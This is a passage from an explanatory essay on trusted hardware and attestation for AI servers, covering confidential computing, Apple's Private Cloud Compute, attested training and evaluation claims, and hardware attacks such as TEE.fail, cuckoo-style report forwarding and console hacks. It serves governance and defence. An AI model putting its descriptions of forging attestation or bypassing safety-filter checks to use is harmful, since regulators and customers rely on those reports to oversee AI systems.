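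Somebody has to close this gap by maintaining a revocation list of software that is no longer acceptable despite its valid signature. The Trusted Computing Group recommends recording both the signer and the exact hash, so that a verifier can find out from the signer which versions it has withdrawn. A verifier that had only the hashes would need a central database of all companies' withdrawn versions.

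Revoking software too early also causes harm. If a computer receives the new revocation list before it has replaced its old boot loader, secure boot will prevent the computer from starting. Old installation discs and recovery drives may stop working too. The list is one of the secure boot settings recorded in register 7, so changing it can lock a BitLocker disk unless Windows first seals the key to the new value. Companies therefore have good reasons to introduce revocations slowly, but a computer will keep accepting the flawed software until it has the new list.

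## What can attestation prove about a server running an AI model?

A TPM reports which software started a computer, but that isn't enough for a cloud company's customer. The company controls the software underneath the customer's own, so it could read the customer's data in memory even if the computer started correctly. AI models also do most of their arithmetic on graphics processing units (GPUs), which have their own firmware and memory. Chip makers have responded by building trusted execution environments (TEEs) into server processors and GPUs. A customer can check these remotely before sending any data, and a model's owner can check them before sending the weights.

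### A virtual machine that its host cannot read

Cloud companies divide their servers into virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the program that manages these virtual machines, can read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP prevent this. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) explain in *C8s* that the processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with keys the hypervisor never has. The processor also hashes the virtual machine's firmware, kernel and initial files before its operating system starts, and signs a report of the hash with a key that can be traced back to the manufacturer. The host's firmware has no part in this measurement, whereas a TPM's record depends on the computer's first firmware to measure correctly.

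Nvidia's confidential computing mode, available since the H100, extends the protected area to the GPU. It shields the GPU's memory from the host and encrypts traffic between the GPU and the CPU. A model's weights stay in GPU memory while the model runs, so protecting only the CPU would leave them exposed.

### From two reports to one key

The owner of a model can encrypt the weights, send them to a rented server, and release the key only if the server passes attestation. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, built a system that does this with TDX and an Nvidia H200 GPU. A key service running in its own TEE decides whether to release the key.

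1. The owner checks the key service by attestation, then gives it the decryption key and a list of acceptable measurements.
2. The cloud company starts the virtual machine, and the server measures it.
3. The virtual machine sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU signs a report containing this number and measurements of its firmware and settings.
4. The virtual machine checks that the GPU's certificates lead back to Nvidia and that Nvidia hasn't revoked them. It then compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.
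5. A signing program from Intel turns the processor's report into a quote. The virtual machine sends the quote and the GPU's report to the key service.
6. If both are acceptable, the key service lets the virtual machine sign a hash of the AI application. If that hash is also on the list, the service releases the decryption key.

Releasing a model's decryption key only after attestation works like sealing, except that a remote service holds the key instead of a chip. This restricts the model to approved software on approved hardware, provided nobody has an unencrypted copy. The service can refuse later requests for the key, but it can't take back a key that a virtual machine already has.

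The separate check on the application covers a case the other two miss. Administrators of Kubernetes, a tool many companies use to manage software across many servers, can open a command line inside a running virtual machine without invalidating its quote. Schambach and colleagues therefore give the keys only to the application and disable the functions that would let an administrator copy its memory.

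In the design by Asad and colleagues, a thief gains little by forwarding another computer's report, as in the cuckoo attack. A protected virtual machine generates a key pair, and the signed report ties the public key to that machine. Anyone who encrypts a message with that key knows that only this virtual machine can read it, even if other computers relay it. The protection fails if someone has extracted the key that signs the reports.

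Checking the virtual machine and GPU took Schambach and colleagues about 1.2 seconds, and checking the application added about 0.015 seconds. These checks would probably take longer in a real deployment. They ran the verifier on the same server to avoid network delays, and skipped some checks because their processor was a pre-production model and their verifier didn't recognise all the GPU's measurements.

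### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares performance on the same workloads with and without protection, using one server with eight B200 GPUs. The table gives the loss in output per second for models answering requests and the extra time per step for training. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Workload | GPUs | Cost |
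|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), answers of 2,048 tokens | 4 | 1.5% |
| The same | 8 | About 3% |
| The same model, answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, corrected software | 1 | Usually about 1% or less; 6.5% at worst |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model | 8 | 11% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
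| The same, with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

The GPUs do arithmetic at almost full speed, and the delays come from communication. Each command from the processor to a GPU takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, and encryption reduces the bandwidth between GPUs by 10 to 18 per cent. Reading a prompt requires a large exchange of data between GPUs, while writing each token of the answer requires little, so the relative slowdown shrinks as answers get longer. Training slows down more because the GPUs exchange results constantly.

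The loss of more than a third was mainly a software problem. The standard program normally copies each finished token back to the processor while the GPU starts on the next. In protected mode the GPU had to wait for the copy to finish. The corrected version does the copying in the background again. Schambach and colleagues measured a loss of 35 to 63 per cent of output on a single H200 running a small model. The loss was smallest when they processed many requests together. An operator who hasn't tuned the software may therefore lose far more output than the headline figure of 1 to 3 per cent.

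Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops confidential computing systems, so they have an interest in low figures, although they published the high ones too. They also measured only one server, whereas developers train the largest models across many. Nvidia's protected mode blocks the fastest way of moving data between GPUs in different servers, so 10 to 13 per cent may be too low an estimate for those models.

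### Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for a phone, and originally ran it only on its own chips in its own data centres. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets requirements that apply to Apple as well as to outsiders. Apple's engineers must have no privileged access to a server, even to fix a serious outage, and nobody may expand privileged access by loading more software while the server runs. An attacker should also be unable to target a specific user's data.

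Apple lists each release of the server software in a public log. According to the passage of Apple's announcement that ComputerBase reproduces, the phone encrypts its request and then locks the key so that only servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log can unlock it and read the request.

The phone makes this check automatically for every request. It can't judge whether a release is any good, so the log is useful only if people inspect what is in it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for downloading each release, checking the log's consistency and running the server software on a Mac. The Mac version has a modified kernel and start-up process, so researchers can't test those parts exactly as they run on the servers. Apple also released the source code of selected components, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute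 Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024).

This resembles Certificate Transparency. Apple could still release harmful software, but it couldn't send one person's requests to a special version without publicly listing that version. Users still have to trust Apple for the check, because Apple also writes the phone software that performs it.

Measurements can also leave out parts of a server that matter. SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple’s OS 27*, a post on a technology company's blog, describes a flaw that let an attacker write files with full privileges. The flaw was in the first ordinary program to run when a server starts. According to the post, attestation covered the installed software but not the configuration files that this program writes, so a server with altered settings could have produced a correct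 attestation report. Apple has fixed the flaw. Other parts of the system depend on people following procedures. Apple (2026) published a report, with the accountants Ernst & Young, on its controls over the system that prepares the servers for use.

In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres. Its newest models come from a collaboration with Google that the companies announced in January 2026 (Shrivastava, 2026, *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*). The largest, AFM 3 Cloud Pro, runs on B200 GPUs (HotHardware, *Apple Taps NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs In Google Cloud*), the type that Asad and Grunseid tested. The servers combine Intel's TDX, Nvidia's protected mode and Google's Titan security chip.

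Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes two safeguards that Apple added because it can no longer rely on having built the whole machine. The first is a ledger of every Google server in the system. Apple can add entries to the ledger but can't remove them. The ledger guards against tampering in the supply chain and gives Apple advance knowledge of particular machines, which Parno recommended as a defense against cuckoo attacks. The second safeguard applies to any component that could leak users' data. Apple requires its attestation to rest on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so stealing one vendor's signing key would not be enough to forge a report.

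Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) adds that the keys sit in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input, so a flaw in the program that reads users' requests doesn't directly expose the keys. Not all of these protections were in place at launch. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reports that Apple planned to add the full set gradually during testing.

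Other AI companies have published work on the same technology. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's 2025 report with Pattern Labs on running models in protected virtual machines, a 2025 post by the browser maker Brave and a 2024 post by OpenAI on secure infrastructure. The paper describes companies as "exploring" protected virtual machines, which is weaker evidence than a service whose software outsiders can check. Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure rent out GPUs with a protected mode, so a company doesn't need its own data centres to offer such a service.

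### Signing a claim about training or testing

A regulator may want to know more than which software a server loaded, such as which data trained a model or how the model scored on a test. Property attestation can prove such facts without revealing the underlying files. PAL\*M, which Chantasantitam and colleagues released in January 2026, applies it to large language models. It runs an operation inside a TDX virtual machine with an H100 GPU, hashes all inputs and outputs, and includes the hashes in the signed quote.

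| Stage | What the quote can support |
|---|---|
| Data | This dataset resulted from processing that one; these statistics describe this dataset |
| Training | This model resulted from training this design on this data with these settings |
| Modification | This model resulted from fine-tuning or compressing that one |
| Evaluation | This model got this score on this test |
| Use | This model gave this response to this request, or to this request within this conversation |

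Quotes can form a chain. If one quote shows that fine-tuning produced a model with a certain hash, and another shows that a model with the same hash gave a certain response, a verifier can trace the response back to the fine-tuning data.

Training data is often too large for protected memory, so the program has to read records in random order from an ordinary disk that the server's owner controls. If the program hashed the whole file first, the owner could then change a record before the program used it. PAL\*M instead hashes each record, together with its position number, as the record enters protected memory. It multiplies these hashes and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime, so the order of reading doesn't affect the result.

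For example, suppose the prime is 101 (the real one has 2,048 bits) and three records have the hashes 12, 35 and 58. Multiplying the hashes in any order and dividing by 101 leaves a remainder of 19. If the owner alters the last record and its hash becomes 59, the remainder is 35. Including the position number stops the owner from supplying record 7 when the program requested record 3.

The next table compares running times with and without these measurements. Both versions ran with TDX on, so the added time comes on top of the slowdown from confidential computing. The first four rows show runs in which the data stayed on disk.

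| Operation | Without | With | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing 1 per cent of a book collection | 236 s | 379 s | 60% |
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 401 min | 425 min | 6% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 min | 262 min | 1% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 13% |
| Answering 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s | 13% |
| Proving a single response from Llama-3.1-8B | 15 s | 43 s | 198% |

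Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11 per cent for common operations, which is lower than some of these figures because they express the added time as a share of the total time, including the added time itself. Proving one response is slow mainly because hashing the 15-gigabyte model takes most of half a minute. Hashing for 50 prompts takes only about one second longer, so the time per response falls quickly as the number of prompts grows.

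The researchers tested models of up to 8 billion parameters on a single GPU and left training across many machines to future work. Using Tamarin, a program that searches for ways to break security protocols, they confirmed that an attacker who controls the server's software can't forge a claim. This result assumes that the processor and GPU work as their makers describe, and it doesn't cover side channels or physical attacks, such as tapping the wiring to the memory or swapping the GPU.

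Asad and colleagues exclude physical attacks too, and say they trust whoever houses the machine. In a cloud, that is usually the company whose hypervisor they distrust. This trust may be acceptable to a customer who mainly fears a rogue administrator but, as with a TPM, it is much less acceptable to a regulator who suspects the machine's owner.

### Loaded, filtered, safe

Attestation can support the claim that a server loaded a particular model file. The weights usually load after the virtual machine has started, so the first measurement may not include them. But if approved software hashes the weights and adds the hash to the report, a verifier can compare that hash with the hash of a model that someone has already examined. This would catch a company that offers one model and runs a cheaper one. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that it is not uncommon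 for organisations to be suspected of running a different program from the one they claim.

Hardware can also support the claim that a safety filter ran on a particular request. PAL\*M has no ready-made claim about filters, but its users can add new kinds of measurement. A user could hash the request, the filter, its verdict and the response, and put the hashes in one quote. The measurement of the virtual machine would identify the code that sends each response through the filter, and someone would have to read that code to check that no response can bypass the filter. The quote would then show that the filter examined the response, though the filter might still have made the wrong decision.

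Neither of these proves that a model is safe, and nor does a signed test score. Suppose a model refuses all 1,000 harmful requests in a test, and a quote proves that the test took place and that nobody altered the result. A model that complied with 0.3 per cent of such requests, or 3,000 in every million, would still have about a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score (0.997 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.05), so the test can't confidently rule out that failure rate. Even this estimate covers only requests like the ones in the test and, like Apple's error rate for Face ID, is a poor guide to what a determined opponent could do.

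If an official body published a list of models it considers safe, hardware could prove that a server runs one of them, but the label "safe" would depend entirely on that body's judgement. Allen and colleagues give a simpler example of this limit, in which a trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular website, but not that it is raining. Asad and colleagues write that the hardware protects the execution environment, "not the application logic". A model on the list could still behave harmfully in a way nobody had noticed, just as an approved boot loader can have an unknown flaw.

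## Which attackers do these devices stop, and at what cost do they fail?

An attestation report from a server is convincing only if nobody has tampered with the server's hardware. HSMs, phones and TPMs depend on similar assumptions about who might attack them and how close the attacker can get. A games console may have circuits as good as those in a module kept in a guarded safe, but the console's owner can spend years attacking it in private.

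A 1991 article about IBM's security products sorts attackers into three classes, which Anderson and Markus Kuhn summarise in *Tamper Resistance – a Cautionary Note*. Class I attackers are clever outsiders who may not know the system well, have only moderately sophisticated equipment and usually look for an existing weakness. Class II attackers are knowledgeable insiders with specialised training, good instruments and potential access to most of the system. Class III attackers are funded organisations that can assemble teams of specialists.

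These classes rank attackers mainly by skill and money, but access can matter more. A hobbyist who owns the device may succeed where a government with only a network connection fails. And once an expert publishes a method, people with far less skill can follow it. Sorting attackers by access gives a longer list:

1. A remote intruder can run software and send commands but can't touch the hardware.
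2. A thief has the device in hand but not the passwords.
3. A dishonest operator works for the institution that runs the device, has valid credentials and can come back to it day after day.
4. An owner in possession can open the device at leisure, buy more of them to practise on, and keep everyone else away.
5. A state laboratory can take a chip apart layer by layer.
6. The manufacturer designs the chip, signs its firmware and may install its keys.

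### What the makers promise

The next table shows which of these attackers the three device families and server TEEs are meant to stop. The entries follow the papers by the IBM 4758's designers, Apple's descriptions of the Secure Enclave, Parno's account of what the TPM's designers intended, and Intel's and AMD's position on physical attacks. "Unsaid" means that protection is neither clearly promised nor ruled out in these sources.

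| Attacker | HSM (IBM 4758) | Secure Enclave | TPM | Server TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder | Claimed: nobody can copy the keys | Claimed: the operating system never gets a lasting key | Claimed: software can't rewrite the record | Claimed: the host's software can't read the memory |
| Thief | Claimed: opening the casing erases the keys | Claimed: a limit on passcode guesses | Excluded | Excluded |
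| Dishonest operator | Claimed | No separate operator | Claimed for software, excluded for hardware | Claimed for software, excluded for hardware |
| Owner in possession | Claimed: the same casing | Unsaid: the device works for its owner | Excluded | Excluded |
| State laboratory | No guarantee | Unsaid | Excluded | Excluded |
| Manufacturer | Partly claimed: the private key never leaves the module | Partly claimed: Apple has no copy of the phone's unique key | Unsaid | Unsaid |

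A security claim covers only what it states. A claim that keys can't be copied, for example, doesn't rule out an attack like the one on DigiNotar, where the intruder signed hundreds of false certificates without needing to copy a key. A claim can also turn out to be wrong, as Apple's claim to limit passcode guesses probably did when police began using GrayKey.

Only the HSM is designed to keep a secret from someone who has the device and is free to open it. None of the four offers full protection against its manufacturer. Apple, for example, signs the software that uses the phone's unique key. A TPM or TEE uses a certificate from its maker to prove that it is genuine, so a dishonest maker could certify an imitation.

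### TEE.fail

Excluding physical attacks matters because some of them don't require a laboratory. Earlier research put the cost of one kind, which uses equipment attached to a server's memory, at about $170,000. In 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University did it with equipment that cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that they used this equipment and physical access to extract attestation keys from Intel machines that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date.

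The attacker also needs control of the operating system's kernel, as Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*. This is an obstacle for an intruder in a data centre, but not for the owner, who installed the operating system. On AMD's newest server processors, the team extracted a signing key from a program inside a protected virtual machine, which is less serious than extracting an attestation key.

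Chuang and colleagues used a stolen attestation key to pass Nvidia's attestation while running AI software with no protection. They presented a GPU report from a different computer as their own, a new application of Parno's cuckoo attack. A customer who relied on that attestation would have sent private data to a machine whose owner could read everything.

The team also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet could trade ahead of customers without being caught. BuilderNet assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and processes millions of dollars a month. It uses Intel's TEE so that the people running its servers can't see or exploit customers' trades. Allen and colleagues report that trusted computing now has a part in building nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

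A single break did more damage to Secret, another blockchain network. All of its participating computers stored the same master key in their TEEs, so extracting the key from one computer exposed the entire network's confidential data. The network's currency was worth $57 million.

TEE.fail, which works on servers with newer DDR5 memory, followed about a month after two similar attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. Those worked only on servers with the older DDR4 memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

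Intel and AMD responded that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat model, the list of attacks a product is meant to resist. Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". They disagree about who the customer is. Intel and AMD designed server TEEs for data centres, where the operator provides the guards and locks. But many blockchain projects chose TEEs so that nobody would have to trust the operator, and some let any computer join if it presents a valid report. For these projects, excluding physical attacks removes most of the protection they wanted.

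Nobody can repair the processors already in use, because the weakness is in the circuit that encrypts memory, and Intel has indicated that an update to the processor's internal code can't change that circuit. Intel's earlier TEE for ordinary PCs had stronger memory encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version gave up some of that strength to protect up to a terabyte, which is closer to what a large program needs. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for new hardware that offers both the stronger encryption and the larger capacity.

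### Proving that a machine is in a guarded building

If the hardware can't resist someone who opens the server, a customer can try to keep untrustworthy people away from it. But ordinary attestation doesn't show who has custody of the machine. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects began checking where machines are located after TEE.fail.

In September 2026, Sakurai, of the Japanese company Acompany, proposed that the organisation looking after a machine sign its own certificate for the processor's unique identifier. Every server processor with a TEE has such an identifier, which appears either in its attestation report or in the maker's certificate for its attestation key. A customer carries out ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier matches one the organisation has certified.

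An attacker who has extracted a key from a machine at home will fail this check, because the maker's certificate ties the key to a chip that the organisation never certified. If the organisation sells a machine or suspects it has been compromised, it can revoke its own certificate for that machine without waiting for Intel or AMD.

The check adds only about 5.2 milliseconds to attestation on Intel's TDX and about 5.5 milliseconds on SGX, an older Intel TEE. That is 36 per cent of the time the ordinary check takes on TDX and 4.5 per cent on SGX. The percentages differ mainly because the SGX test included a trip to a remote verification service, which made its baseline longer. An alternative that adds a TPM takes 300 to 550 milliseconds just to get a quote.

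The certificate proves that an organisation once registered this chip and hasn't since withdrawn it. If a dishonest employee carried the server out of the building, or carried the equipment in, the certificate would stay valid until somebody noticed. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's machines and leaves guarding and purchasing to the organisation. Security then depends on guards, locks and inventories, much as it does for the internet's root key. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts the organisation, but a regulator who suspects it would be relying on the organisation's own signature as evidence.

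The existing alternatives differ mainly in who vouches for the machine. AMD can issue a special signing key to a cloud company, and Intel offers a certificate of ownership similar to Sakurai's, but each covers only its own maker's processors. The Proof of Cloud Alliance instead keeps a shared public register of chips and their locations. Members may inspect a machine in person as part of registration, and a majority must approve each new entry. Sakurai considers this an expensive burden, which it is for a company certifying its own servers, but a regulator that distrusts the company would need an outside witness.

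### When the owner is the attacker

Games console makers have the longest experience of defending a device against its owner. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), they sell consoles for less than they cost to make and earn their money on games. An owner who can run copied games therefore costs them money, and that owner has the console at home and as much time as they like to attack it.

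The Nintendo Entertainment System of 1985 had a lock chip that kept restarting the console unless it found a matching chip in the cartridge. Prado's *Breaking the console* recounts how owners disabled the console's lock chip, after which any cartridge ran. This worked because the chip could interrupt the console but supplied nothing the console needed to run.

Microsoft's first Xbox, released in 2001, depended on a secret key to decrypt its startup software, but every Xbox contained the same key. In *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*, Huang (2002) describes how he recovered it in three weeks of spare time as a student at MIT. Taking the chip apart would have required a specialised laboratory, though companies sold that service, and commercial equipment for observing the relevant connection cost more than $25,000. Huang built his own for about $50 a board, using some parts he already had from his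 thesis. As with TEE.fail, a resourceful amateur could carry out the attack for far less than the price of professional equipment.

Sony kept the PlayStation 3's most important secret, the private key for signing software, out of the console, but lost it through a mistake in how it made signatures. The signatures relied on the same equation as those in TPM-Fail, and Sony used the same *k* every time. Two signatures gave two equations that could be solved for the only two unknowns, *k* and the private key. Researchers revealed the mistake in December 2010, and George Hotz then published the key. The key worked for every console that trusted it, and Sony couldn't easily revoke it because the consoles' root of trust relied on it.

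The Xbox One, released in November 2013, lasted much longer (TweakTown, *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*). Microsoft's engineers assumed that the owner could tamper with anything outside the main chip. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019) explains that the console doesn't trust anything it reads from disk, flash storage or even main memory. Microsoft also changed the keys between software versions. In 2024 researchers published ways to take over the kernel, but according to RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), breaking one version didn't let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games.

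The exception was the Boot ROM. In early 2026, a little over 12 years after the Xbox One's launch, the researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented Bliss, an attack on it that no update can block. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a report that the attack lets the owner run any software at every level and decrypt the console's games and firmware.

The Boot ROM had only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, which Microsoft had reviewed heavily. But Gaasedelen used fault injection, which doesn't require a programming error. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* reports that finding settings that worked reliably took millions of trial runs, and even then only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded.

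The protection still partly holds. According to KitGuru, Bliss works only on the original 2013 model, not on the Xbox One S, the Xbox One X or the newer Xbox Series consoles. Twelve years was probably long enough for Microsoft, which had moved on to another generation of console by then. A rule that has to last as long as the hardware would need a different standard.

Console makers can also penalise tampering without relying on a secret stored in the device. Sony can refuse a modified PlayStation 4 access to its online network, and Prado notes that for people who value online play, losing access outweighs the benefit of running unauthorised software. The penalty works because the owner continually wants a service from the maker, so it would be much weaker against an owner who bought a machine to use offline.

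### The cost per device

Microsoft aimed to make hacking the Xbox One cost more than ten games, or about $600, rather than to make it impossible, according to 3mdeb's account of a 2019 talk by Chen. At that price, an owner is better off buying games than hacking the console to get them free.

Whether a design meets such a target depends on how the cost divides between developing an attack and repeating it. If developing the attack costs *F* and applying it to each further device costs *m*, then the cost per device for *N* devices is

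*F*/*N* + *m*

Suppose an attack costs $1 million to develop. If all devices share a key, publishing that key reduces *m*, the cost of attacking each additional device, to practically zero. If each device has its own key, the attacker might have to spend $700 on parts and labour for each one.

| Devices attacked | Cost per device with a shared key | Cost per device with separate keys |
|---|---|---|
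| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,700 |
| 1,000 | $1,000 | $1,700 |
| 100,000 | $10 | $710 |

For a single device, the two designs are almost equally strong. With a shared key, the cost per console falls below Microsoft's $600 once the attack spreads to about 1,700 consoles, but with separate keys it never falls that low, however many people use the method. Huang's attack on the first Xbox belongs in the middle column. Bliss is closer to the right-hand one because it requires physical work on each console, but part of it can still be shared, since anyone can study firmware that one person has decrypted.

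The target also has to match what the attacker stands to gain. A $600 cost may deter someone who wants ten games, but $1,000 of equipment would not deter a BuilderNet operator who could profit from millions of dollars of trades each month.

Development costs tend to fall as researchers publish their methods, and AI systems that search firmware for flaws could make them fall faster. Chuang and colleagues and Semiconductor Engineering don't credit AI with any part of the work on TEE.fail or Bliss, so neither attack can be used to measure this effect. AI would probably do less to reduce the cost of opening and modifying each machine by hand. A design that relies on a high development cost (*F*) is therefore riskier than one that keeps the cost per machine (*m*) high.

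For attestation, a high cost of breaking each device can overstate the security. Each Intel processor has its own key, so breaking one doesn't expose the others. But if a verifier accepts a report from any genuine processor, the attacker needs only one key. That key can sign reports for a thousand unprotected machines, and the cost per false report approaches zero until Intel revokes it. A verifier that knows which chips to expect can force the attacker to break more processors, because machines sharing a stolen key would all have to present the same chip's identifier, and one processor can't plausibly do the work of a thousand.

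## Who can change the rule after the chip has been sold?

Whoever holds the key that signs a chip's firmware can usually change the rule, even years after the chip was sold. Most of the rules a device enforces are programs, and the device accepts new programs signed with that key. A new version could remove a limit on passcode guesses or add a restriction that the buyer never agreed to. Breaking the chip's protection, by contrast, takes equipment, skill and usually physical access.

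Secure boot and rollback protection restrict which firmware the owner or a thief can run on a chip, but the firmware's signer can always issue a newer version. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) apply this to AI accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. They suggest that new firmware might make existing accelerators stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renewed their authorisation. Such an update could add a rule to a chip sold without one, with no change to its hardware.

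A chip maker can give up the power to change a rule after sale by putting the rule in unchangeable code, such as Apple's Boot ROM, but then it can't repair that code either.

### The order to Apple

On 16 February 2016 Sheri Pym, a federal magistrate judge in California, ordered Apple to help the FBI search an iPhone 5c. The phone belonged to San Bernardino County, which had issued it to an employee, Syed Rizwan Farook. He and his wife had killed 14 people the previous December. The county agreed to the search but didn't know the passcode.

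The order called for Apple to supply software that would disable the setting that might erase the phone after ten wrong passcode guesses, let the FBI submit guesses electronically, and add no delay between guesses beyond what the hardware imposed. It did not call for the passcode or an encryption key. The order suggested a signed file that would run in the phone's temporary memory, leave the stored data unchanged and work only on this phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let the FBI send guesses from elsewhere.

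The phone's design made this possible. The iPhone 5c had no Secure Enclave, so its operating system enforced both the erasure and the growing delays, and the phone would accept a different operating system if Apple had signed it. The government acknowledged in a later filing that it couldn't change the software without Apple's source code and signing key. It had not demanded them because it thought Apple would like that even less, but it suggested that Apple could hand them over instead, which would take its programmers less work.

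The order's legal basis was the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple asked the court to cancel the order, estimating that the job would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. It argued that Congress had never given courts the power to require such work, and that forcing it to write code was compelled speech. Apple also expected other prosecutors to make the same demand for more phones.

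The government replied that the order covered a single phone. That was technically sound, because changing the phone's identifier in the file would invalidate Apple's signature. But Apple's worry about later orders was also reasonable, because adapting and signing the software for another phone would have taken much less work than writing it the first time.

No appeals court ruled on whether a government can make a company sign software that weakens its own product. On 29 February James Orenstein, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, refused a similar request about another iPhone. On 21 March, the day before the hearing in California, the government asked for a delay because an outside party had shown it a possible way to unlock the phone in that case. A week later it told the court it had the data, and Pym withdrew the order.

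### A second approval from the owner

Moving the guess limit into the Secure Enclave would not have solved Apple's problem by itself, because Apple signs the Secure Enclave's software too. Apple's later chips seal some keys to the exact version of the software, so even a new version signed by Apple cannot unlock them.

Apple's security guide describes how a genuine update keeps access to the owner's data. The version already running can encrypt the necessary key again so that the expected new version can recover it. The iPhone asks for the passcode before it installs an update. If somebody forces new software onto a locked phone, the key hasn't been re-encrypted for that software, so it runs without access to the data. On recent models, the separate storage chip that counts passcode guesses is a further obstacle.

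A change to the rule now takes effect only with both Apple's signature and the owner's passcode. This protects the phone well if the police seize it and a court then orders Apple to sign a change. It protects less well against a weakened version sent out as a routine update, since most owners enter their passcode with no way to judge what they are approving.

### Keys that leak and certificates that expire

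A signing key can also leak. On a PC, the manufacturer installs a platform key, which controls who may change the lists of software that secure boot accepts. In July 2024 Binarly, a firmware security company, reported that several large manufacturers had shipped computers with a sample platform key from their firmware supplier, American Megatrends. The sample was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and manufacturers were supposed to replace it. Somebody had posted the private key in a public code repository in 2022, encrypted with a four-character password. Binarly found more than 200 models that relied on the sample key. Anyone with the private key and administrator rights on one of these computers could add malware to the list of accepted software.

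A manufacturer can replace a compromised platform key by sending out new firmware, if owners install it. The computer manufacturer MSI had a harder problem in 2023, when intruders stole and published its signing keys. Some were for Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a computer's earliest firmware against a key whose hash the manufacturer has permanently burned into the hardware. Binarly counted 116 MSI products with leaked Boot Guard keys. MSI could not replace these keys on computers it had already sold, so the leak will last as long as those machines do. Replaceable keys avoid this problem, but they give somebody the power to change them after the sale.

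The authority to change a rule can also expire. Microsoft's original Secure Boot certificates date from 2011, and the main ones expired in June and October 2026. Firmware doesn't normally refuse a boot loader because a certificate has expired, and Microsoft's guidance was that PCs without the 2023 replacements would still start and receive ordinary Windows updates. But they would stop receiving new protections for the start-up software, including additions to the list of revoked boot loaders, so the rule they enforce would gradually go out of date.

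Microsoft could not replace all the certificates alone. Replacing the certificate that authorises changes to the lists requires a signature made with the platform key of each computer's manufacturer. If a manufacturer has closed or stopped supporting an old model, owners of the affected computers may never get the new certificate automatically. Requiring two companies' approval makes the update system harder for either to abuse, but also lets either block an update by doing nothing.

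### Should the owner have the last word?

Apple's later design is meant to protect the owner. A chip that enforces a rule on its owner must instead guard against the owner. Security researchers argued about this in the early 2000s, when the computer industry was promoting the TPM as "trusted computing". In a 2003 essay, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, Anderson argued that trusted computing would transfer control of a PC from its owner to the companies that wrote its software. He pointed out that security engineers call a component "trusted" when its failure can break the system's security, so the word doesn't guarantee that the component will behave well.

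His main objection was economic. A word processor could seal its documents so that no competing program could open them, and a business that wanted to switch would then need permission to read its own files. He also worried about censorship, because a company or court that controlled the keys could make a document unreadable everywhere. These fears have come true only partly. TPMs in PCs mainly protect disks and check for malware, and ordinary office documents are not locked this way, but games consoles do run only what the maker approves.

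In *Trusted Computing: Promise and Risk* (2003), Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, proposed an "owner override" to keep the security benefits of trusted computing and remove the threat to owners. It would let an owner who was physically present at the computer have it sign a report describing software other than what was running. If a bank's website accepted only one company's browser, a customer could use another and have the computer report the accepted one. Malware couldn't use the override because it can't press a button on the machine. An employer could still check what software its laptops were running, because the company, not the employees, would have the override.

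The main objection to Schoen's proposal is that a report is worthless to other people if its subject can falsify it. Suppose a regulator limits how much computation may go into training a model. With an override, a developer could exceed the limit and sign a report showing half the real figure. Any design that lets the owner falsify reports has this problem. Attestation would still be useful to the owner, but not to anyone who distrusts the owner. Schoen accepted that loss because he thought companies would mostly use such reports against their customers.

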